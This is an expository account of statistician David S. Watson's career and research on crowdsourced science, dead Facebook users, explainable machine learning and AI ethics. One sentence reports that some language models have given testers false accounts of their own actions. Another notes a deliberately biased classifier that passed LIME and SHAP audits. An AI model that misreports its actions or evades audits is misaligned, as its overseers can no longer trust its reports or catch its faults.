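# David S. Watson: career and research from the Oxford Internet Institute to King's College London

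## From philosophy and publishing to an Oxford doctorate, 2007 to 2021

David S. Watson trained first as a philosopher and then became a statistician of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. He has been Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Informatics at King's College London since September 2022. He lists machine learning and causality as his research interests on his staff page, King's College London's *David Watson*. Much of his work is in interpretable machine learning, or explainable AI, the study of methods for explaining what machine learning models do.

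Watson came to statistics late. According to his curriculum vitae, he studied for a BA in philosophy at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire from 2007 to 2011, then was an assistant editor at HarperCollins in New York from December 2011 to September 2014. He worked there mostly on fiction and poetry. In the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), he recalls his excitement when he read *The Philosophy of Information* during his time at HarperCollins. The book is by Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who puts information at the centre of philosophical inquiry. In October 2014 Watson began a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, with Floridi as his supervisor.

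By then he had not sat in a mathematics class for seven years, as he told an interviewer for the Oxford Internet Institute's *David Watson* page. He took statistics in his first term and further courses in data analysis in his second, and in the third he taught himself the programming language R because his thesis needed it. (His college, St Hugh's, gave him prizes for verse translation and creative writing the same year.)

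### Crowdsourced science

Watson's master's thesis was about scientific projects in which volunteers do part of the research online. Staff at Zooniverse, the largest platform for such projects, gave him a dataset of its 2014 activity logs. Watson recalled in *Studying the Impact of the Zooniverse* (2016) that he and Floridi then revised the thesis significantly. The result, their first paper together, appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in late 2016.

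Zooniverse began in 2007 with Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers sorted photographs of galaxies by shape. In *Crowdsourced science*, Watson and Floridi (2016) explain why astronomers can trust these volunteers, starting from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each member of a jury is right more often than chance, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If jurors do worse than chance, the opposite holds. A project that relies on amateurs therefore needs to check their work. Galaxy Zoo saved classifications only from volunteers who had correctly identified at least 11 of 15 test images. On average 38 people classified each galaxy, and the organisers gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the rest. The volunteers agreed with professional astronomers in more than 90%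 of cases, about as often as the professionals agreed with one another.

Condorcet's theorem also requires jurors to err independently, and the volunteers did not entirely do so. They reported too many anticlockwise spirals, probably because most people are right-handed. Astronomers found this bias and corrected for it, which fits the paper's second argument. Watson and Floridi borrow a measure of knowledge from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Let T(p) be 1 if a claim p is true and 0 if it is false, and let C(p) be a researcher's degree of belief in p, from 0 to 1. The value of the researcher's judgment is then

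V(p) = 1 − |T(p) − C(p)|,

so that someone 90% sure of a truth scores 0.9. A theorem that Goldman credits to his co-author Shaked states that researchers who know how probable a claim was beforehand, and how strongly the new evidence bears on it, can expect V to rise when they take the evidence into account. Even poor votes help, provided the experts know how poor they are. Watson and Floridi admit that the theorem is rather trivial in most settings, because researchers seldom know these quantities. They think Galaxy Zoo comes close, since 38 opinions on each galaxy give a fair estimate of how far to trust the verdict.

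Watson and Floridi also offer statistical evidence. The volunteers' catalogue of basic galaxy shapes held 738,175 objects, while the largest that professionals had compiled by eye held 48,023. Watson and Floridi also compared 62 Zooniverse articles with 5,522 articles by other scientists who had used the same public data. Nearly half of the Zooniverse articles were among the most cited fifth for their year and data source. They did not appear in more prominent journals than the other articles, so the choice of journal does not explain the gap. Watson and Floridi concede that novelty and good publicity might partly explain it, and citations measure attention more directly than truth. The evidence about how discoveries happened is probably more interesting. Volunteers discussed objects that fitted none of the categories on the site's forum, and through these discussions astronomers learned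 of a large green gas cloud, now known as Hanny's Voorwerp, and a new class of small galaxies. Watson and Floridi conclude that the knowledge belongs to the whole system of people and machines, and they call for a "sociotechnical turn" in the philosophy of science. They limit the method to projects with too much data for experts, tasks that need little expertise, and work that computers cannot yet do reliably.

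After discouraging months of job hunting, Watson joined the Centre for Translational Bioinformatics at Queen Mary University of London in November 2015. Michael Barnes, who led his group, hired him as what Watson calls a "young and woefully underqualified data scientist". He analysed genomic data, including data from psoriasis research, and says he learned more from applied projects there than from years of classroom study. He stayed until December 2018, more than a year into his doctorate, and for part of that time also wrote articles and built simulations for *The Economist*.

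### The doctorate and the dead of Facebook

Watson returned to the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2017 for a doctorate, again under Floridi. According to Green Templeton College's *David Watson*, a profile from his doctoral years, he was a founding member of the Digital Ethics Lab, a research group at the institute. He spent his second year, from October 2018, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the national institute for data science and AI, on a studentship with a grant of £6,700. The year changed the direction of his career. He met Matthew Kusner, a machine learning researcher who became his second supervisor and then moved from Oxford to University College London. Kusner introduced him to a colleague there, Ricardo Silva, whose group studies causality and became, in Watson's words, a "second academic home". During 2020 he was also director of research and development at ThermoAI,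 a New York company working on industrial combustion.

His most exacting reader at Oxford was Carl Öhman, a fellow doctoral student who studied what happens to people's data after they die. Researchers in that field often justified its importance by the presumed number of dead users, but nobody had rigorously estimated that number. Öhman and Watson (2018) set out to do so in *Are the dead taking over Facebook?*, which *Big Data & Society* published in April 2019.

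They took expected deaths and population by age for each country up to 2100 from United Nations projections, and used a script to collect counts of monthly users by age and country from Facebook's advertising tool. For each country, they fitted one smooth curve for the death rate at each age and another for the number of users at each age. Multiplying the two and adding up over ages gives the number of users who die in a given year. Since nobody can know how Facebook will grow, they worked out two extreme cases. In the first, nobody joins after 2018 and users leave only by dying. In the second, Facebook grows by 13% a year in every country until everyone is on it.

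| | No new users after 2018 | Growth of 13% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Users who die, 2018 to 2100 | 1.4 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Dead outnumber living | after about 50 years | not before 2100 |
| Share of the dead in Asia | 44% | 42% |
| Share of the dead in Africa | 10% | 36% |
| Share of the dead in Europe | 18% | 8% |
| Countries with most dead users | India, United States, Indonesia | India, Nigeria, Indonesia |

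Öhman and Watson call both scenarios implausible and expect the truth to lie between them. They report standard errors of about 11 million for the lower total and 97 million for the higher, but these cover only the curve fitting and are much smaller than the gap between the scenarios. Facebook's user counts were also disputed, and the data excluded anyone under 18. The model assumes that users die at the same rate as other people of their age in their country, although people online in poorer countries tend to be richer and probably live longer. The projected scale holds despite these limitations, with hundreds of millions of dead users by 2060, most of them outside the West.

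Öhman and Watson use these numbers to argue that universities, libraries, states and other bodies should share control of the archive. A company keeps data for as long as doing so is profitable, and the historians and descendants who would benefit later have no say in the decision. Öhman returned to the subject in his book *The Afterlife of Data*. *Researcher wants to see shared power over data of deceased* (2024), an Uppsala University article about the book, gives the prediction that the dead will outnumber the living on Facebook in 30 to 40 years. That is somewhat sooner than the paper's estimate, and it leaves out the condition that no new users join.

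### Black box models in medicine

Watson's doctorate dealt with models too complex to draw on a page, unlike those in the Facebook study. A medical example shows why this matters. Suppose a hospital has records of several thousand pneumonia patients, including their age, blood pressure, other illnesses and whether they died. In supervised learning, a computer trains a model on labelled examples like these to predict a known target, here death, and researchers check its accuracy on patients they left out of the training. In unsupervised learning there is no target. The computer looks for patterns in the records, such as groups of similar patients, which may or may not correspond to different forms of the disease.

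The random forest is a widely used model that combines many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 65 or has low blood pressure, and is built from a random part of the data. To predict a patient's risk, the forest averages the answers of all the trees. A doctor can follow one small tree but not five hundred at once. This makes the forest a black box model, which means that anyone can see its predictions but its inner workings are too complex for a person to follow.

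In a well-known case, an algorithm for predicting death from pneumonia classed patients with asthma as low risk. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment helped them so much that they appeared to have better than average chances of survival. The pattern was sound as a prediction about patients who received that care, but it was dangerous as a guide to treatment, because a doctor who relied on it to send asthmatics home would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. A variable can help to predict an outcome without causing it, and a model's accuracy alone does not show which variables are causes.

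*Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms*, published in the *BMJ* in March 2019, discusses this case. Watson wrote the article with Krutzinna, Floridi, Barnes and three medical researchers from Manchester and Glasgow. It presents the case as an example of overfitting, in which a model follows the peculiarities of its own sample. That label seems slightly off, since more patients from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern, and the mistake was to treat a predictive pattern as a causal one.

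Watson and his co-authors do not want doctors to give up black box models. They cite a theorem that no single technique is best for every problem, and they point to the harm of leaving good tools unused when about 12 million people a year are misdiagnosed in the United States. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem does not show that simple models perform worse on medical data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that only models people can understand should be used for high-stakes decisions. Watson and his co-authors instead propose better explanations, of two kinds. A model-centric explanation describes all the patterns a model has found, which might help researchers learn about the disease. A subject-centric explanation shows one patient why the model produced its result in their case.

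They also support a patient's "right to explanation", but are inconsistent about its legal status. They first treat such explanations as a legal duty under the European Union's data protection regulation of 2018, then acknowledge that scholars dispute whether the right exists. Floridi himself had argued in 2017, with Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, that it does not. The article's main point, which does not depend on the law, is that the field has to agree on what counts as a satisfactory explanation before anyone can build tools to explain a diagnosis.

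### The thesis

Watson takes up that question first in his thesis, submitted in January 2021, asking what makes an explanation of a supervised learning model, or of one of its predictions, satisfactory. His second, practical question is whether researchers can build reliable methods that explain any such model without looking inside it. He sees three uses for these methods: auditing a model for discrimination, checking that it works for the right reasons, and learning from it what people have not yet discovered.

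The thesis has eight chapters, including an introduction and a conclusion. Chapters 2 and 3 review the debates about algorithms in social science and philosophy, as well as the existing statistical tools, which chapter 4 criticises. In chapter 5 Watson proposes the "explanation game", a formal framework in which two players improve an explanation through questions and answers. Chapters 6 and 7 present two new statistical methods, one for testing whether a variable adds information that the others lack, and one for tailoring the explanation of a single prediction to the person who wants it. Watson wrote chapters 2 to 7 so that each could also become a separate paper, and the audience shifts from philosophers to statisticians over the course of the thesis.

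The chapters share three requirements. The first is that explanations be causal. Watson follows the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation must show how the outcome would change if someone intervened on its conditions. Watson adds that it must also specify what is being intervened on. In the pneumonia case, deleting "asthma" from a patient's record would raise the predicted risk, so asthma lowers the model's output, but this does not mean that asthma protects the patient. Watson thinks the popular tools often blur the distinction between causal claims about the model and causal claims about the body.

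Explanations must also be pragmatic, meaning that they answer a particular person's question. This comes from Floridi, who holds that a question has a definite meaning only in a context, for a purpose, and at a level of abstraction. A level of abstraction is his term for the set of observable features used to describe a system. A researcher studying lung disease and a patient deciding on treatment may need different explanations of the same prediction. This may seem to let people pick whatever explanation suits them, and that worry is one reason for the last demand.

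Watson wants explanations to be severely tested, an idea he takes from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a claim would very probably fail if it were false. In his adaptation of Mayo's illustration, he weighs himself on two scales before a long holiday in Argentina, along with a copy of Floridi's book, which weighs exactly one pound. When he returns, both scales show that he has gained about ten pounds, while the book still weighs one. If he had not gained weight, it is hard to see how both scales could be wrong by the same amount for him and still be right about the book. Watson thinks explanations of models should be tested similarly, so the developers of explanation methods should report how often their methods go wrong. Most of the leading tools did not include these error rates.

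He presents the three demands as neglected in this field, not as new. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence shortlisted the thesis for its 2021 dissertation award, placing it among the top 2% of entries. Watson acknowledges that he treats models as sealed because he assumes companies will keep regulators away from their code. If regulators did gain access, he writes, they could use more efficient methods made for each type of model, but they would then have a separate standard for each.

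## Philosophical work: anthropomorphism, explanation and pragmatism, 2019 to 2025

Watson also began writing about AI for philosophers as a doctoral student, at first alone. In *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, Watson (2019) objects to describing computer programs as if they were people. He focuses on neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units loosely based on brain cells. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are right. The comparison with brains is as old as the technique. When the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented an early network in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

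### Networks and minds

Watson accepts that neuroscience inspired these models and that their results are impressive, but he calls them "brittle, inefficient, and myopic" compared with brains. They are brittle because tiny changes to an image can make them misclassify it. In one example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a good image classifier labelled it a gibbon. Watson attributes such attacks to generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks trained against each other to produce realistic data. This seems to be a mix-up, since the panda example came from a different method. He also reports a study in which people could make sense of many doctored images, but points out that it left out attacks like the one on the panda.

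To show that neural networks learn inefficiently, Watson cites a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that a mother doesn't have to say "cow" 10,000 times before her child recognises one. His evidence that they are myopic is that a network's prediction for a picture of Kim Kardashian improved after her eye and mouth were moved to the wrong places. Like Hinton, he attributes this to max pooling, a step that condenses the image between layers and loses information about where its parts were.

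Much of this criticism applies to the image classifiers of the 2010s. The leading models of 2026 can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which Watson thought impossible for most networks, though they first train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They answer in sentences rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, and most do not depend on max pooling. Watson's point about brittleness has held up best, since people still find odd inputs that make capable models fail or ignore their instructions. His judgment that deep learning was "vastly overhyped" has aged badly, though his narrower claim that networks learn differently from people has held up better.

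He finds more interesting analogies in three techniques that few people outside data science know. The lasso helps to fit a model when most variables are useless, as when only a few of several thousand genes affect a disease. It chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where y holds the n known outcomes and X the variables. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. Since every weight adds to the penalty, useless variables tend to end up with a weight of zero. Watson compares this with sensory gating, the process by which the brain shuts out irrelevant sights and sounds.

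Watson likens bagging, the random forest's method of averaging many models, to Condorcet's jury. The likeness is imperfect for the same reason as at Galaxy Zoo, because trees trained on overlapping data do not err independently. Boosting trains models one after another, each on the errors that remain. If the first model predicts £200,000 for a house worth £260,000, the next is trained to predict the missing £60,000. Many neuroscientists think perception works similarly, with the brain predicting what it will sense and correcting its errors.

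Watson does not claim that the brain literally runs any of these procedures. He thinks people focus too much on how a model is built and too little on what it does. This seems right, but it also helps the case for neural networks. He notes himself that a common way of training them resembles bagging, and that the method that adjusts their weights resembles the same theory of perception as boosting does.

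The ethical argument depends less on the technology of 2019. Societies leave risky decisions to experts who are accurate, whose reasoning others can trust, and who are responsible for what they decide. A good expert usually has all three qualities. Watson thinks that when a program is as accurate as an expert, people assume it has the other two qualities as well, although no algorithm can be morally responsible for a prison sentence. The people who chose to use it are still responsible, and describing algorithms in human terms makes this easier to forget. He offers no experiment showing that people reason this way. If they do, better models make the problem worse, because their accuracy is more impressive.

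The article reached some readers outside philosophy. The former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2020) discussed it on his blog, and Watson repeated its warning in Inverse's *They, robot*, an article about robots and voice assistants. In *Meet our new researchers from the Department of Informatics*, a King's College London interview from his first year as a lecturer, he names anthropomorphism as the biggest misconception about AI and says that even people who "know" a chatbot does not think or feel are tempted to pretend that it does. He adds that AI is "just a tool" and that humans always choose how to use it. He gives no argument that chatbots do not think, and the evidence of 2019, which was mostly about sorting pictures, cannot settle the question. "Just a tool" also describes a program that scores loan applications better than it describes the agents of 2026, which work through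 long tasks without asking a person about each step, although people still decide whether to deploy them.

### The explanation game

To hold a bank or a hospital responsible for using an algorithm, people need to know why the algorithm produced its result. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi set out to define what makes a good explanation. The paper dates from December 2019, appeared in *Synthese* in 2020 and became the fifth chapter of Watson's thesis.

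The two players, Alice and Bob, cooperate. Alice wants to know why a black box model, f, made a certain prediction. Bob can run f on any input and see its output, and he tries to help Alice predict for herself what f would do in similar cases. This is easier than explaining nature because a model's predictions depend only on its inputs, the same input normally gives the same output, and the model takes little time or computing power to run.

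Suppose f reads handwritten digits and has mistaken a 1 for a 7. Alice first states which other prediction she wants to compare with f's answer. A 7 has no closed loops, which explains why f did not predict 8 but not why it did not predict 1. She then chooses a level of abstraction, which here would probably be strokes and curves instead of pixels. She also lists the actions open to her, such as using the model or scrapping it, and the possible causes of the mistake. She states how probable each cause seems and how good or bad the result of each action would be under each cause. Bob supplies a family of models that might serve as explanations, a measure of error, and a rule for giving more weight to cases close to Alice's.

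A round then has four steps:

1. Bob translates the inputs and outputs of f into Alice's terms. He might turn pixels into strokes, and the ten possible digits into "1" and "not 1".
2. He queries f many times and trains a simpler model, g, on its answers.
3. Alice asks what would happen if something were different, for instance if the digit had a bar through it. From Bob's answers she builds her own model, h, of how g behaves.
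4. She revises her probabilities and works out which action is now best.

Watson and Floridi score the explanation on three measures. Its accuracy depends on how well g predicts f, its simplicity on how well h predicts g, and its relevance on how much Alice can expect to gain from her best action. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because Bob could write out the whole formula of a network with a hundred million parameters, which would match f perfectly and teach Alice nothing. Watson and Floridi judge simplicity by whether Alice understands, since they see little use in a measure that ignores the listener.

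The players keep the scores separate and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of explanations that they cannot improve on one score without losing on another. Alice picks from these. She can also set limits on the inaccuracy, complexity and irrelevance she will accept. If every explanation on the frontier exceeds her limits, she must relax them or start a new round with different inputs, for example by moving from single genes to groups of genes that work together. Watson and Floridi think that explanations at different levels of abstraction may be impossible to rank against one another, but that together they can give Alice a fuller picture.

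Given enough data, the players are almost certain to reach the frontier under three conditions. First, the families of models from which they draw g and h must have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points each family can label in every possible way. A family without this limit could fit any data, so a good fit would be weak evidence. Second, it must be possible to work out the effect of every change Alice asks about. Third, Alice must be rational, revising her probabilities by Bayes's theorem and choosing the action with the highest expected value. The guarantee covers only the inputs the players started with, and the best explanation in those terms may still be a poor one. The game also runs in reasonable time only if Bob has some way to narrow down his translations, since even 30 variables have more than a billion subsets to try.

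The condition about changes is easy to meet when Alice asks only about the inputs of f, but it often fails in cases of suspected discrimination. For example, a lender might leave race out of its model but use postcodes, which can stand in for race. Bob then has to estimate how race and postcode are related in the world, and loses the advantages of studying a sealed model.

### Alice and the bank

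In the main example, a bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. It refuses Alice, who is black and poor, and cites her finances as the reason. This explanation is true and simple, but it would be just as true to cite her race, and the law in this example forbids only racial discrimination. Watson and Floridi call the problem counterfactual eclipse, because a true explanation hides the one that matters to the person asking.

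Alice can sue or not. At first she thinks wealth and race equally likely to be the reason, and she values the possible results like this:

| | Refused because of wealth | Refused because of race |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | −1 | 5 |
| Do not sue | 0 | 0 |

Bob offers one explanation based on wealth and another based on race. The wealth explanation wrongly predicts that poor white applicants are refused, and the race explanation wrongly predicts that rich black applicants are. If applicants are equally likely to be rich or poor and black or white, and wealth is independent of race, each explanation is wrong a quarter of the time. Both are perfectly simple for Alice. Watson and Floridi then assume that either explanation would make her 90% sure of the cause it gives. After the wealth explanation, suing has an expected value of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so staying at home, which is worth 0, is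 better. After the race explanation, suing has an expected value of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4. The race explanation is therefore more relevant, while the two are equally accurate and simple.

The example shows why relevance matters, but its arithmetic is less convincing. It treats wealth and race as competing explanations whose probabilities add up to one. At this bank, a change in either would have got Alice her loan, so learning that wealth mattered gives her no reason to doubt that race did. Bob could also tell her the whole rule, which is never wrong and only slightly harder to understand. The measure of relevance also gives higher scores to explanations that make Alice's prospects look good. Before any explanation, she could already expect to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 by suing. The race explanation raises that expected gain but does not change her decision. Decision theorists usually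 value information by how much it improves a person's choice, which would have been a safer measure.

Watson and Floridi use the game to criticise LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that describe a model's behaviour near one case by giving each variable a weight. Both explain how a prediction differs from the average, so Alice could not use them to ask why she got an average credit score instead of a good one. No tool in use at the time took account of the user's goals.

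### Objections to the game

Playing the game is demanding because Alice needs exact probabilities and values for everything. Watson and Floridi reply that physicists learn from idealisations such as frictionless planes, that Alice can start with vague inputs and refine them, and that "Alice" may be a team with software. These replies defend the game as a way to think about explanations, but they don't show that playing it would help people understand models better, and the paper includes no trial with human players.

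In the thesis, Watson adds the objection that explanations could regress infinitely, since if Bob explains one model with another, the second would seem to need explaining too. The rules suggest that the regress can stop once Alice can predict g by herself, because Bob then has no more to explain. But prediction may not amount to understanding. Watson and Floridi themselves cite John Searle's story of a man who handles Chinese characters correctly by following rules, without knowing what they mean.

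The charge of relativism is that if an explanation is only good relative to a particular person, then any explanation is acceptable. Watson and Floridi answer that once Alice has fixed her inputs, including her preferences, anyone can check the scores. This does not always identify a single best explanation, since each one on the frontier is better than the others in some way, but it does rule out many.

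The other objections are to the whole field. Cynthia Rudin denies that models people can understand must be less accurate. She argues that when many models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be understandable. Watson and Floridi reply with the same theorem as in the *BMJ*, that no technique is best for every problem, but concede that it counts against their position as well as hers. Their stronger reply is that companies would keep even a simple model secret, so outsiders would have to treat it as a black box anyway. That is a reason to study explanation tools, but it does not help a hospital choose a model.

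John Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is a double standard to demand explanations from algorithms, since people cannot reliably explain their own decisions either. Watson and Floridi agree that people are unreliable but draw the opposite conclusion, because a judge who discriminates can deny it, whereas researchers can query a model thousands of times to find out what it relies on. They add that deliberate deception is "not (yet)" among the harms of algorithms. That has since changed for language models, some of which have given testers false accounts of their own actions. But their explanation game never relies on a model's account of itself, so the argument about querying models still holds.

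### Sociotechnical pragmatism

Watson believes that the quality of an explanation depends on who it is for and what purpose it serves, and this belief also shapes his view of AI policy. He first set out that view in the second chapter of the thesis, and a later version, *In Defense of Sociotechnical Pragmatism* (2023), appeared in the yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024), which *AI & Society* published online that December, gives the full statement. Jakob Mökander, who has written widely on auditing AI systems, is joint first author with Watson.

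The paper describes two opposed stories about AI. In sociotechnical dogmatism, technology drives progress and attempts to restrain it do harm. In sociotechnical skepticism, technology deepens injustice and cannot solve social problems. Watson and colleagues stress that these are simplified types, which few people hold in full. They use a list of assumptions from the philosopher John Danaher to show how skeptics differ. Dogmatists believe that we can establish the relevant facts, that there are values by which to judge them, that the judgement will be favourable, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Kate Crawford, who writes about the miners and data workers behind AI, disputes only that the benefits outweigh the harms. More radical critics doubt that there are objective facts or values at all. According to the paper, this leaves them without grounds for preferring one policy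 to another.

The alternative, sociotechnical pragmatism, holds that people should judge an AI system in its context, by stated goals and measured results, and against whatever would otherwise do the job. A welfare algorithm, for example, usually replaces a bureaucracy with its own flaws rather than one wise official. Watson and colleagues cite work on housing vouchers and school funding, where officials treat very different needs as equal because they sort people into broad categories. Algorithms might draw finer distinctions.

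The paper tests the idea on fairness. Its opening case is a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of benefit fraud. Watson and colleagues blame a system called SyRI, but they appear to have confused two affairs. The accusations came from the tax authority's pursuit of childcare benefit fraud, and SyRI was a separate system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020. The general problem, which does not depend on this case, is that researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness and several of the most popular conflict with each other.

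Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A lender that somehow approved exactly those who would repay would meet one definition of fairness, because it would treat people with the same true outcome alike. But it would approve 80% of one group and 60% of the other, which violates a definition that requires equal approval rates. To equalise the rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. Dogmatists offer software to remove bias and tend to hide this choice. Some skeptics reject the whole attempt to put fairness into numbers. Watson and colleagues want the people affected to help decide which definition to use and how much accuracy to give up for it. They warn that refusing to automate returns decisions to the institutions that produced the biased records. This is a fair point about many existing proposals,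 though a skeptic could answer that those institutions should be reformed too.

Watson and colleagues treat explainability in the same way. Rudin argues that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise it would be the model itself. They reply that a map is also simpler than the land and still helps people find their way. In one success for explanation tools, researchers who examined a model that forecasts Arctic sea ice found a feedback between the ice and the atmosphere that others had overlooked, and many climate models now include it. The comparison with maps is less reassuring for a patient, because people have long experience of where maps fail, but explanation tools often come with no estimate of their errors.

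Watson and colleagues give little space to worries about artificial general intelligence. They note that some researchers want to slow AI down because they expect it to become too powerful, rather than because it doesn't work. This position shares assumptions with dogmatism and conclusions with skepticism, so it doesn't fit on a spectrum between the two. They later say audits and similar measures can help with both present and long-term risks, but this leaves out the hardest part of the disagreement. Pragmatists try things, measure the results and correct their mistakes, while people who fear very powerful AI think some mistakes could not be corrected.

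*AI Pragmatism* (Watson, 2025), an opinion piece for King's, makes the argument for a wider public. Watson imagines a bank that uses AI to speed up loan decisions. Faster loans are good for borrowers, but a system built only for speed may reject people unfairly because of discrimination in its training data. The bank should therefore ask what it wants to improve and whether its targets are the right ones. Watson calls British standards for high-risk uses such as medicine "piecemeal", and wants skeptics to help write better ones. He argues that if they refuse to take part, they leave power with reckless technologists. He calls pragmatism "the only realistic way forward", which is a strong claim because the method does not specify which goals to choose.

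The division into dogmatists and skeptics also tends to conflate ethical questions with epistemological ones. The 2024 paper pairs enthusiasm for technology with a belief in complete and objective explanations, yet one of its main examples of dogmatism is the journalist Chris Anderson, who thought that enough data would make explanations unnecessary. Rudin appears among the skeptics, although her complaint that explanations are not faithful to the model makes sense only if there is a fact about what the model does. Watson and colleagues do argue that the two are connected, because someone who denies that there are facts about harm will struggle to justify a policy for reducing it. But this applies only to the most radical skeptics, and most of the critics the paper discusses rely on such facts to make their case.

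## University College London, 2021 to 2022: testing explanations and finding causes

In January 2021, the month he submitted his thesis, Watson joined University College London as a postdoctoral research fellow in the Department of Statistical Science. He stayed until August 2022. According to his curriculum vitae, he researched causality and machine learning, helped supervise doctoral students at the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence, and lectured on graphical models, which represent variables and their links as a network. He worked most closely with Ricardo Silva. Watson, Silva and Matthew Kusner wrote a 2021 conference paper with Limor Gultchin, a computer scientist at Oxford, on complex causes and the intermediate variables through which they act. In 2022 Watson, Silva, Kusner and three others released a method for calculating bounds on the size of a treatment's effect.

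Much of what he published in this period began in his thesis. Its fourth chapter, "Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning", describes what he thinks is wrong with the field and became an article in *Synthese* in 2022.

### What is wrong with explanations

In Watson's main example, an accurate model diagnoses a man called Jack with a rare disease. Jack has no symptoms and the treatment is dangerous, so he and his doctor, Jill, want to know why. Lowering the heart rate in his record might change the diagnosis, but as with asthma in the pneumonia case, this would explain how the model behaves, not what is happening in Jack's body. Watson's first criticism is that explanation tools rarely make clear which of the two they are explaining.

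He uses this distinction to settle a dispute about how to measure a variable's importance. Some researchers shuffle its values among the patients and see how much worse the predictions get. Critics object that shuffling creates impossible patients, such as pregnant men, and that a model may do badly on them even if pregnancy has nothing to do with the disease. They prefer to test whether the variable adds any information to the others. This is a test of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once certain others are known, knowing one gives no further information about the other. Watson thinks each side is right about a different question. An auditor looking for discrimination wants to know how the model behaves, even on unlikely inputs, while a researcher studying a disease must consider how the variables are related in the body. This seems right, although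 a symptom can pass the conditional test without causing the disease.

Watson's second complaint is that explanations lack error rates, which is why he calls for severe tests. If the model curves sharply near the case that LIME or SHAP is explaining, a variable's weight can be positive, negative or zero depending on how wide a neighbourhood the tool uses, but the user sees only one answer. Other researchers have built a deliberately racist classifier that passed audits with both tools. A severe test must catch false claims and also have a high chance of finding effects that do exist.

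Watson's last complaint is that the tools treat an explanation as a finished product, when people usually reach understanding through dialogue. An answer that satisfies one person may only raise further questions for another. Watson designed the explanation game as such a dialogue. But dialogue makes error rates harder to control. Someone who tests 20 false claims, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one to look true. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how many questions the person asked.

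### Conditional predictive impact

Watson and Marvin Wright, a statistician at the Leibniz Institute for Prevention Research and Epidemiology in Bremen, devised an answer to the complaint about error rates before Watson took his post in London. In *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Watson and Wright (2019) ask whether a variable improves a model's predictions when the model already has all the other variables. The paper became the sixth chapter of the thesis and appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2021.

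The test relies on knockoffs, synthetic variables that other statisticians had invented a few years earlier. A knockoff of blood pressure has the same statistical relationships with age, weight and the other inputs as real blood pressure does, but it contains no further information about who dies. The researcher trains a model f on real data and then measures its error on new patients twice, once with their real blood pressure and once with the knockoff. The conditional predictive impact, or CPI, is the average rise in error:

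CPI = (1/n) Σᵢ [L(f, z̃ᵢ) − L(f, zᵢ)],

where n is the number of patients, L is the error, zᵢ is the real record of patient i, and z̃ᵢ is the same record with the knockoff. If blood pressure adds nothing, the CPI should be about zero or less. To test this, the researcher divides the CPI by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual rises. Suppose that error rises by 0.03 on average among 400 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.015 and the ratio is 2, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. For small samples, Watson and Wright randomly swap the labels "real" and "knockoff" within each patient's pair of errors, and count how often this gives a CPI as large as the real one.

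An older method retrains the model without the variable and compares the two models. Watson and Wright need to train only one model, which saves a lot of time when there are thousands of variables to test.

Watson and Wright tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. Each dataset had 1,000 records and ten correlated variables, whose effects on the outcome rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.9. In half the scenarios the effects were linear. In the others, they depended on whether a variable was in the middle half of its range. They generated 10,000 datasets and trained four kinds of model on them: linear regression, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. They accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm.

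The test kept to that limit with all four models. When the outcome was a number, its power to detect real effects reached 100%, except when Watson and Wright used linear regression on nonlinear data. The linear model had not learned the pattern, so replacing a variable did little harm to its predictions. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 94.7% and 95.6% of the time. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, when they measured error by counting wrong answers, the intervals from the standard test contained the true value as little as 74% of the time, probably because replacing a weak variable changes very few answers. This problem did not occur with the label-swapping test or with a finer measure of error.

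Three rival methods did worse than the CPI on nonlinear data. One raised false alarms in up to 100% of cases with random forests. Another kept false alarms down but found almost nothing, though it was the best of all on linear data. In a separate comparison with the original knockoff procedure, the CPI had more power when variables were unrelated and less when they were strongly correlated. This is a weakness because correlated variables are the main reason to use a conditional test.

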